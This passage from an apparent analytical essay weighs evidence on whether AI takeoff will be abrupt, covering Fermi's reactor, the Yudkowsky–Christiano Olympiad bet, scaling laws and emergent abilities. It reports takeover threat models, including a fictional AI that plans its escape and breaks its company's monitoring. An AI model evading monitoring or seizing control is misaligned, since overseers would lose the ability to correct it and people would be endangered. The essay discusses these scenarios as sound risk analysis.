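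He starts low for several reasons. Ideas get harder to find. By one leading estimate, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on them. AI research also depends on many components, and one that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest. Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

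Thorstad then examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in design ability can lead to a much larger advantage in what one designs, as when Alan Turing helped invent the computer and the average person did not. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that returns were high at one point, while an intelligence explosion requires high returns at every step. He finds that several of Bostrom's examples merely describe AI improving rapidly, or restate the hypothesis, without giving evidence for it.

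Readers of the summary disputed how much this proves. One pointed to economic models in which research keeps getting harder but growth still accelerates sharply, provided that AI can replace most human workers and companies can keep making more of it. Another answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but counts them as one of five reasons for doubt and asks for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. A third asked what evidence, short of an actual intelligence explosion, would convince Thorstad.

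At prior odds of 1 to 99, a person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, and no observation from before a takeoff is likely to be that strong. A very low prior can thus be as hard to correct in time as a threshold model. Placing the burden of proof on the model also doesn't determine how low its prior should be. The history of technology gives a rough guide, since AI Impacts found ten jumps of a century's worth of progress across 37 trends, which makes such events uncommon but hardly extraordinary.

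Thorstad's doubts also apply to an explosion lasting a year or two, so they lower credence in fast continuous takeoff as well as abrupt takeoff. They lower it more for abrupt takeoff, because a bottleneck that adds three weeks to every round of improvement would prevent a takeoff within days but might barely slow one that lasts two years.

### Whether the end is easier to predict than the path

Yudkowsky's usual defence is that the end point is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, and this is often true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is about one in a billion billion. Likewise, nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, but we know they will beat any human.

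In both cases, though, people can predict the outcome from past observations. Physicists have watched enormous numbers of similar atoms decay, and chess programs have played a great many games. Critics add that a theory that predicts an outcome usually also predicts some of what happens before it. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where in the sky it will appear next month.

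The defence has a more basic flaw when applied to takeoff speed. Both sides already agree that AI will end up far beyond human ability, but they disagree about how long the last stage will take. Abruptness describes the path rather than the end point, so a defender of abrupt takeoff has to show that the final weeks are easier to predict than the years before them. That is possible if somebody understands what happens at the threshold, as Enrico Fermi did when he built the first nuclear pile.

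### What Fermi knew

Fermi's pile was a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago stadium. It would sustain a chain reaction once k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, reached one.

Fermi could measure how close he was. Below the threshold, a neutron from an outside source starts a chain that dies out, and the total number of neutrons in the chain is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

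This comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The count climbs more steeply as the pile approaches the threshold, and anyone who knows the formula can calculate k from the count. Fermi had already practised on smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. As the full-size pile grew, he calculated that it would reach the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers, according to the encyclopedia article *Chicago Pile 1*.

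The measurements also led the builders to change the design. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, reports that the plan called for a roughly spherical pile, but control measurements showed that the pile had reached critical size before the sphere was complete.

On the afternoon of 2 December 1942, Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches. Yudkowsky writes in *Cascades Cycles Insight* that Fermi announced that the line on the recorder would now climb and keep climbing, and it did. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that Fermi brought k to 1.0006 and let the radioactivity double every two minutes. He shut the pile down after 28 minutes, when the radioactivity had increased 16,000-fold. He raised k no further because he knew that some neutrons are released with a delay, which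 keeps the reaction slow, and that raising k by another 0.65% would let the reaction run on prompt neutrons alone.

Someone who judged the pile by its useful power would have had no warning. But the theory behind it ruled out many results before the threshold, so a neutron count at the 40th layer that differed from the prediction would have exposed a mistake. A threshold model can be tested early if it predicts a quantity that people can measure before the threshold is reached.

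Yudkowsky stresses the huge gap in behavior between a pile just below the threshold and one just above it. That gap does emerge in the long run, but how abruptly depends on how long each round takes and how fast k is rising. When k is 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double. A round in Fermi's pile took about a tenth of a second on average, so the reaction doubled in about two minutes. If an AI needed a month for each round of improvement, its rate of progress would take about 96 years to double at the same k. Crossing a threshold is therefore not enough for an abrupt takeoff, which also requires very short rounds or a k that rises far above one.

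Nobody has a theory that supplies these numbers for AI. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed that researchers develop one by formalising how much further improvement each investment in intelligence brings, so that each side could say which curves history had ruled out. A reader of his earlier essay *Recursion Magic* had asked whether anyone could calculate the critical mass of intelligence, as Fermi did for uranium, and the question is still open. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and thinks nobody else knows it either. METR's estimates of how much AI contributes to research at Anthropic may be the closest thing to a measurement of k, but one uncertain estimate from one company can't show how quickly k is rising.

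These examples therefore support a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from them. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described his scenarios as "non-ruled-out models". He offered them to show that a smooth series of earlier designs doesn't guarantee a smooth series of effects. One real case is enough to show that, but it barely constrains the probability of an abrupt takeoff.

### A shortage of bets

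Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined the 2021 discussions, doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano could use bets on events before takeoff in place of a theory of it. As he understood Yudkowsky, a single ability drives impact on the world, and AI will go from not having it at all to having it at human level or above. Christiano thinks there is no such ability, only heuristics that become more and more general. Shah concluded that the two agree on almost everything that will happen before that ability appears, so they have no bet that "resolves before the end times".

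Yudkowsky's remarks mostly support this. He told Shulman that his view "permits but does not mandate" surprisingly powerful AI tools in the last couple of years. Shulman did find one event on which they differed, a sudden large improvement in automated programming or competition mathematics from a single discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view, but he declined to predict it for the next three years and said only that it became more probable as the end approached.

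Small differences like this provide evidence slowly. If Yudkowsky gives certain events a 60% chance, Christiano gives them 50%, and Yudkowsky's figure is correct, it would take more than a hundred independent questions, on average, for the results to favor him by ten to one. The two men did eventually bet on how soon AI would solve mathematics olympiad problems, but that is a single question and only loosely related to takeoff. Shah's point is therefore close to right in practice, though it concerns the evidence available and doesn't make either view less likely to be true.

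### Collier and Harms

The fullest statement of the complaint about stubborn believers is Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that the magazine Asterisk published in September 2025. Collier accused them of being "persistently unable to update their priors". She wrote that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed people would craft AI by hand and concluded that it would end up with alien values. The book emphasises that developers now grow AI by training it, but reaches the same conclusion. Collier also complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences and never argues for it, although progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws.

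Opposite facts can support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares may have one good argument about crafted AI and another about grown AI. If so, learning which kind developers would build should not have changed their minds, but they also can't claim that AI being grown makes disaster more likely.

Yudkowsky has sometimes updated. Collier herself credits him with admitting that he was too sceptical of neural networks, and he has conceded that he was wrong about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. His claim about that gap was part of his takeoff model, so the concession should lower credence in abrupt takeoff, even if his other views stay the same. Whether believers are stubborn matters mainly to readers who rely on their judgment. Someone who adopted a high credence because Yudkowsky was confident has reason to lower it, while someone who was persuaded by the argument from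 chimpanzees has to re-examine that argument.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the case for danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't need an intelligence explosion. The book's fictional scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much until humanity has lost control. He also mentioned AI 2027, a forecast that extends existing trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion. He agreed that gradual progress would give people valuable time to learn from weaker systems. But he argued that the first AI able to take over the world must still have the right goals on the first attempt. He compared this to having only one chance to deflect an asteroid, however much people already know about rockets.

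In the comments, Collier conceded that her wording had been too extreme because she had conflated an intelligence explosion with other kinds of sudden change. She still thought the book needed a radical discontinuity between the first general AI and earlier systems. The book claims that every current plan is certain to fail, and she saw no way to be certain of that if earlier systems resemble later ones. She would have agreed had it claimed only that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high.

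Much of the argument then concerned the book's story, in which a company leaves an AI named Sable to think for sixteen hours and it plans its escape. Collier took this to imply that no safeguard can hold beyond some level of intelligence. One commenter answered that Sable differs from its predecessors only in degree, and that three technical advances in one generation are normal for AI. Another thought Collier had a point, because Sable's reasoning changes in a way that suddenly breaks the company's monitoring.

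Collier also doubted that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. Success would depend on how people and other AIs responded, and on slow practical work such as biological experiments. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AI would surpass human experts but still be unable to seize control alone.

If Harms is right, a person can stop expecting an abrupt takeoff and still be almost as worried about AI. But the danger he describes also involves a threshold. AI ability may rise smoothly until it reaches the point where an attempt to take over would succeed. Years of gradual progress are weaker evidence against that threshold than against a sudden leap in ability, since every AI so far could have been below it.

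## Whether early jumps would have counted as support

Yudkowsky has sometimes treated a sudden advance in AI as evidence for his side of the argument, so by conservation of expected evidence he should also count the absence of such advances against it.

Yudkowsky claimed two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and EfficientZero in 2021, as support for his view. He and Christiano then bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

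### What a missing jump is worth

Suppose a jumpy view of AI gives a 30% chance that a certain field will see a jump within a few years, and a smooth view gives 10%. If the jump happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.1, or 3 to 1 in favor of the jumpy view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would put the jumpy view at 75% after a jump and about 44% after no jump. The absence of a jump changes her credence less because it was likely under both views.

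But misses are common, and their ratios multiply, so five misses slightly outweigh one jump. The table shows the combined ratio after ten fields have each had an independent chance to jump.

| Jumps seen in ten fields | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 1 for the smooth view |
| 1 | 3.2 to 1 for the smooth view |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 for the jumpy view |
| 3 | 4.6 to 1 for the jumpy view |

Two jumps in ten fields therefore barely change the odds. Someone who counted only the two jumps, and not the eight fields without one, would think the evidence favored the jumpy view by 9 to 1.

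The figure of 12 to 1 holds only if each field is a separate test. In AI, the same few companies use much the same methods and chips in every field, so the misses tend to come together. Suppose the jumpy view is unsure whether AI has entered a jumpy phase. Each field has a 50% chance of a jump if it has, and a 10% chance, the same as on the smooth view, if it hasn't. With even odds on whether the phase has begun, the jumpy view still gives any single field a 30% chance. Yet ten misses now count against it by only about 2 to 1, and further misses cannot push the ratio past 2 to 1, because they are mostly evidence that the jumpy phase has not begun.

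A long period without jumps can therefore nearly rule out the view that jumps are already frequent, but it barely counts against a view like Yudkowsky's in 2021, which expects them later.

### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and it was first trained on games between human experts. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It played against itself, searched ahead from each position, and trained its network to predict the better moves the search found. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, noted that it ran on four of Google's specialised chips, passed human level within three days and was the strongest version up to then.

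Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero favored his view over Hanson's. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than an AI's basic design, yet AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries and played better without it. Hanson had also expected any one laboratory to depend on components from a whole economy of other firms, yet DeepMind had got far ahead with a simple program. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than anyone alive. This happened without any AI improving itself, so he concluded that something like FOOM doesn't require self-improvement.

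Computer Go did improve unusually fast. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs, at their existing rate of progress, might beat the world champion in about a decade. Christiano estimated in 2021 that DeepMind's best system was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, partly because it used more computing power. Astral Codex Ten also accepts AlphaGo as a discontinuity, along with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano's explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before, so DeepMind could make a lot of easy progress.

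Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, so he can't count it as a success of his own forecasting. It can still be evidence for his view. If AlphaGo had a 10% chance on his view and a 5% chance on Hanson's, it would favor Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, even though it surprised them both.

Hanson replied that he doubted one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He had never doubted that AI could progress quickly at narrow tasks. Computer scientists had long been finding simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and did not expect it to be the last one needed. He said that most real problems take a complicated combination of tools, and that managing that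 complexity is the hard part. When a reader complained that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence, Hanson said he was treating it as the difference between having N simple tools and having N + 1.

This answer is largely right about takeoff, and Pope later raised his own objection to drawing conclusions about general AI from Go. But N + 1 understates the result. As the same reader pointed out, earlier game programs had relied on a complicated combination of game-specific parts, and AlphaGo Zero had replaced much of that with one general method. Hanson's view implied that such replacements would have limited success.

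Hanson said the best evidence on whether broad AI has to be complicated would be the complexity of broad systems once they existed. Language models are broad systems with a simple basic design, which counts against him. He also estimated that AI might need centuries to match the breadth of human ability if progress continued at past rates, and that now looks far too long.

Yudkowsky expected Hanson's defenders to say that the real world, unlike Go, contains much information that is slow to gather. He said they should write this assumption down and everyone should look out for evidence that it "might perhaps be wrong", but he did not ask for evidence that it was right. Some such evidence has since appeared, because general AI turned out to need vast amounts of human text, and no laboratory has repeated in general ability what DeepMind did in Go. Anyone who took AlphaGo Zero as strong support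 for abrupt takeoff in 2017 should have reversed much of their update by now.

### EfficientZero

When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked in early November 2021, a new paper had described EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if real, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". EfficientZero built on MuZero, into which DeepMind had put substantial effort, and he considered this line of research the closest thing anyone had to general intelligence.

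Yudkowsky and Christiano first had to work out how large the advance was. The paper reported average scores about 2.7 times as high as the previous best. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores reveals little about how far ahead a program is, and proposed asking how many more frames the older program would need to catch up. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that a version of MuZero that reused old frames would need about four times as many. Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher.

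Christiano then compared the gain with earlier progress. He guessed that the best methods had become four times as efficient in one year and twice as efficient in the next, so another factor of four was not astonishing. Those guesses imply an eightfold gain over two years, or one doubling every eight months. EfficientZero's fourfold gain is two doublings, or 16 months of progress in 12, so it was about four months ahead of the trend. Even a tenfold gain would have put it only about 15 months ahead. Neither gain is large enough to be a discontinuity, though Christiano chose these figures after he had seen the result.

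He also discovered that the record had belonged to SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group, rather than to MuZero. SPR learned to predict the game in more detail, MuZero was better at searching ahead, and EfficientZero combined these strengths. Christiano thought an academic in the field would have expected this combination to do well. Beth Barnes, another participant, found the central idea so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind had not already tried it.

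Christiano said the result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had already put a similar effort into learning these games from few frames and failed. In that case, he would have given a new project of the same size a 10–20% chance of big progress. He thought the likelihood of a fourfold gain depended on how fast earlier progress was, how many people were working on the problem and how directly they were aiming at it, so his view didn't have to either rule out such a gain or make excuses for it.

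An event can't falsify a view that gave it a 10% probability. Even a rival who had been certain of the event would improve his odds only by a factor of 10, and Yudkowsky had not been certain. A rival who gave it 20% would double his odds, then lose about a ninth of them each time a comparable result turned out to be ordinary, so six ordinary results would cancel the gain. Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky could not win much by citing isolated surprises unless he explained how he gave them a higher probability without losing some on "the 90% of boring stuff".

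He still conceded that EfficientZero was some evidence for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky's predictions were a little more spread out than his own.

Yudkowsky argued in turn that if people weren't going to change their minds much over EfficientZero, they shouldn't change them much over a graph of AI records he had shared two weeks earlier as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Christiano was excusing EfficientZero partly because few people had worked on the problem and little money depended on it, but most of the records on the graph also came from fields that were not very profitable.

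The demand is fair, and Christiano didn't really answer it. He said that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance. But smooth progress in neglected fields is only weak support for a view that also allows jumps there.

The smooth progress of general AI since 2019, by contrast, comes from the most crowded and best-funded part of the field. Christiano said in 2021 that anything leading to transformative AI would have more work behind it than the language models of that year, and that he expected no gigantic surprises there. By that standard, smooth progress in general systems counts in his favor, at least for the years after 2021.

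Yudkowsky also weighed the two kinds of evidence too differently. A jump should count for more than a smooth result, but in the earlier example the factors are only 3 and 1.3. He treated a jump as falsifying a view and a smooth result as adding an iota to it, which is a far larger difference.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's real disagreement was about where the decisive advance will come from. Yudkowsky said that if neglected research can produce sudden jumps in progress, his view allows the last step before general AI to come from such research. Christiano agreed that his own worldview depends on this being false. EfficientZero could not settle the disagreement because it did not lead to anything of great economic importance at the time. Christiano said he would have been truly surprised if it had been the crucial ingredient that made robots work.

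### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest of six hard problems for the best school students from each country. In February 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

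Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its systems scored 28 points that year, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. They solved the problem that only five human contestants had solved. But the rule Christiano had fixed for choosing the hardest problem selected a different one, a combinatorics problem that the systems failed to solve.

Before the next contest, Christiano wrote that he would now judge the bet only on the 2025 problems, in a comment on Manifold's prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The competition's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. According to the announcement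 reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI got the same score, but from graders OpenAI chose itself.

Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve in Yudkowsky's favor. Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought the result was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither Google's nor OpenAI's system solved it. Still, AI did win gold, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had given different odds on that outcome.

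The likelihood ratio is 0.16 divided by 0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92 divided by 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor. A reader who had trusted both men equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after the win, and would have moved to 52% for Christiano without it.

That ratio compares two forecasts, each based on a few hours of thought, so applying it directly to two theories of takeoff would be a mistake. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won the bet, his weight as an expert should double relative to Christiano's. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable because neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

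Christiano also said in advance that a loss might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Given his 8% for gold, he must have thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if not. He did not mention how he would update if AI failed, but by conservation of expected evidence, his 30% should then have fallen to about 28%.

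He promised a smaller change if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problems, which is what happened. By his own rule, the result should have left his estimate for a fast takeoff between 30% and 50%, other evidence aside. That estimate also covers steep, smooth curves, so only part of the increase should apply to abrupt takeoff.

### Why the medal mostly measured speed

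An AI could meet the bet's condition without any jump, by improving faster than Christiano expected. The best scores look like that kind of progress. They rose by the value of one problem each year, from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported the full marks in 2026, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The problems vary in difficulty and the scale stops at 42, so the steps are not exactly equal gains in ability, but nothing in the series suggests a leap.

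Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls the gold medal incremental progress, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The systems solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Two months earlier, Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30. Even a model publicly available before the contest could solve the hardest of the five when given several attempts.

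The medal also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI found that only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or less. With a more typical set, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won the bet. In 2024, AI fell one point short of the medal threshold, though it also exceeded the time limit. The result is weak evidence about how sharply AI improves, because the choice of one problem can change it.

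Forecasters had also come to expect the result gradually. Mowshowitz reproduces median forecasts for the date of AI's first gold medal: 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, and 2026 by July 2024. Most of the correction came three years before the medal. Many people were still surprised in the final weeks, and one commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* recalled that the market had stood at only about 40% just before the announcement, but an event with that probability is not very surprising when it happens.

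Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the medal, described it as the next step in a sequence. AI had moved from problems that take the best humans a tenth of a minute to ones that take a minute, then ten, then about a hundred. That is steep exponential growth with no visible break. A mathematician whom Mowshowitz quotes thought, based on METR's chart, that AI had reached problems of about an hour and a half on schedule.

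The result is therefore decent evidence that Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would progress. He had said that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. Faster progress gives some support to fast continuous takeoff over slow takeoff, because it leaves the economy less time to change first. It gives much less support to abrupt takeoff, because the medal is no reason to expect a system to leap past the rest of the world in weeks.

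Christiano had foreseen most of these limits. He wrote in 2022 that the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. He also expected it to reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

### Who applied the rule in both directions

Christiano came closest to passing the symmetry test. He gave probabilities for jumps, said before the Olympiad how a loss would change his credence in a hard takeoff, and accepted that he had lost. In November 2021 he also offered to bet on almost any AI question Yudkowsky chose. His exception for neglected fields was weaker, because it is reasonable only if he also ignores smooth progress in them.

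Yudkowsky partly passed this test. He volunteered a smooth graph as evidence against himself, and he accepted a bet that he thought he would probably lose, at odds that would have cost him little. But he picked out AlphaGo Zero and EfficientZero after seeing them, without counting the fields and papers in which nothing similar had happened. Jumps chosen this way should be heavily discounted as evidence, for the same reason that two jumps in ten fields are worth far less than 9 to 1. He said he found it hard to name future events in advance because, on his view, the future is mostly unpredictable. That may be true, but jumps can't strongly support a view that doesn't imply how often they should occur.

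Hanson gave AlphaGo Zero almost no weight, so he can also give little weight to the absence of later jumps without being inconsistent. For the same reason, he can't claim that absence as much support for his view.

A bet on economic growth would have tested takeoff more directly. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Slow takeoff requires growth at least this fast, while Yudkowsky expected the world to end first. But Yudkowsky could collect only once it was clear that the world would end before four such years had passed. Christiano called this unsatisfying, since it is hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world ends.

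## What the properties of deep learning say about sharp jumps

Bets and the absence of sharp jumps so far change the odds of abrupt takeoff only slowly. Quintin Pope relies less on counting such events and more on the argument that deep learning builds ability in a way that makes a sharp jump unlikely. Someone who accepts his argument can lower her credence in abrupt takeoff a good deal, even if she thinks seven years of gradual progress is weak evidence on its own.

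### Pope's four claims

Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. He expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky expected, "though not necessarily more slowly", so he argues against abrupt takeoff but not against fast continuous takeoff.

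He concedes that AI often gets better at a single task quite suddenly, as models grow or training goes on. But ability across a wide range of tasks rises much more smoothly, and general intelligence covers a very wide range. He did not expect AI to go in one step from being better than people at only some tasks to being better at all of them.

Pope also thinks that powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning methods applied to complex data. Researchers designed the transformer, the network behind most language models, for language alone, but with almost no changes it can also recognise images, process sound and play games. A vision model differs from a language model mainly in its data. If Pope is right, ability should grow as data and computing power grow, and probably no undiscovered design would supply every missing ability at once.

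Researchers had also tried many methods that sound like the beginning of an intelligence explosion, of which Pope lists eleven. For example, they had let networks edit their own weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned), trained networks to train other networks and then themselves, and had language models rewrite their own training data. Most did not work very well. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model helps rewrite the data for its later training, did work well, but it fitted easily into the usual way of building AI.

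The last claim concerns learning while running. Yudkowsky had said that Go programs advanced as fast as they did even though, unlike people, they didn't keep getting smarter as they ran. Pope took this to imply that AI would leap ahead once it gained that ability. He replied that AI can already learn this way and that developers mostly choose not to use it. DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero update itself after each move instead of after each batch of games, if it had also trained a network to judge single moves. OpenAI could let a model learn during a conversation, but this would cost more and users might feed it bad data. Researchers who had built continuously learning systems had not found that they needed vastly less data. Pope thought AI was worse than people at learning this way, but that the difference was only one of degree.

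In reply to Yudkowsky's argument from Go, Pope asked why nobody makes the same argument about sorting lists. DeepMind could probably train a general-purpose network in about a second to sort lists better than any human, without any human-sorted examples. Nobody would conclude from this that AI is about to surpass people at everything. If narrow tasks allow sudden gains, a sudden gain on one of them is poor evidence about general intelligence.

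He added that Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so DeepMind could generate as many practice games as it liked. It could not automatically generate a million scientific advances, each with a score for how useful it was.

### Scaling laws and averages

Pope's expectation of smooth progress comes partly from scaling laws. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the words that actually follow. Technically, loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. As companies train with more computing power, C, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks along a power law:

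reducible loss = A × C^(−b)

Reducible loss follows a power law, falling with no sudden drops as computing power increases. The exponent is roughly 0.05, according to a commenter on Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Ten times as much computing power therefore removes about 11% of the reducible loss, and 10,000 times as much removes about 37%.

Loss is related to ability but is not the same thing. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that a model's loss predicts its average error over many tasks, and left predicting single tasks to later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined the same 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as models grew. These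 results support both of Pope's points, since average error was predictable but performance on most single tasks was not.

An average score can rise smoothly even if the score on every task jumps. If 100 tasks each go from unsolved to solved in one day, on dates scattered at random over ten years, the average rises by about ten points a year, typically give or take three. But if 50 of the tasks depend on the same missing ingredient, they will all be solved on the day it arrives, and the average will jump by 50 points.

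A smooth average is therefore evidence that no ingredient of that importance has arrived so far, but weaker evidence that none will arrive later. To rule out a later one, Pope has to rely on his claim that ability comes from simple learning on a lot of data, which is harder to test than whether a graph is smooth.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that they tested for this by checking whether models perform at chance up to some size and then far better. Examples included reasoning in several steps and some specialised programming tasks. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took this as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger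 models could do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage produced by how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appear with all-or-nothing scores, such as whether an answer matches exactly. When researchers instead measure the probability a model gives each correct word, the same models improve smoothly.

Suppose an answer takes 30 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the 30th power.

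| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 30 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A researcher who scores each step of a long problem sees a model improve from 90% to 99%, while one who scores only the whole answer sees the same model go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

Later experiments found that scoring does not fully explain sharp jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The models differed only in size and in the random numbers used to start training. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a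 continuous measure of error.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the chance of landing in the successful group mostly rose gradually with size. Suppose the chance is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. The most common result then changes from failure to success between the second size and the third, even though the chance rises by the same amount at each step. Companies can't afford to train a large model hundreds of times, so they see only one result at each size, and a lucky result can look like a threshold. There was also a real threshold at three layers, below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the sizes at which most models succeeded.

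In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sharp jumps. They used language models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size and copies saved throughout training. One test gave a model a sequence of numbers and the start of a repeat, then checked whether the model could continue it. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run and earlier on average in larger models. It appeared just as certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use, learned to select the relevant ones.

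The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, which recovered most of the missing ability. Adding one missing component to a model that was otherwise ready produced a skill almost at once, a small-scale example of what a threshold model predicts.

The skills in these experiments were narrow, however, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a transition that comes closest to a general threshold. In a study of 34 transformers, all those with more than one layer suddenly became much better at learning from the text in their input, which helps with many tasks. This happened after they had trained on about 2.5 to 5 billion words or word pieces, which is very early in the training of a modern model. So an ability that many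 tasks use can appear abruptly, but the models were still far below human ability after gaining this one.

Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that scoring can create an apparent jump, but some jumps are real. People who sometimes conclude from the 2023 paper that sharp jumps in deep learning are always an illusion are therefore mistaken. The real jumps hardly weaken Pope's argument, because he had already granted that performance on a single task can jump.

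### How suddenly can steady progress become useful?

Critics of Pope can accept that loss and averages change smoothly and still expect sudden effects. Someone who needs a working program or a valid proof cares about the all-or-nothing score, because an AI that gets 29 of 30 steps right may be no use to them.

The arithmetic of steps also limits how sudden this effect can be. If each step fails with a small probability ε, an answer of n steps is fully correct with a probability of about

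e^(−nε)

To raise the chance of success from 4% to 74%, the expected number of errors per answer (nε) must fall roughly tenfold, however long the answer is. For a 30-step answer, that means reducing the error rate per step from 10% to 1%, and for a 300-step answer, from 1% to 0.1%. Longer tasks therefore become possible later, but their success rates rise no more steeply.

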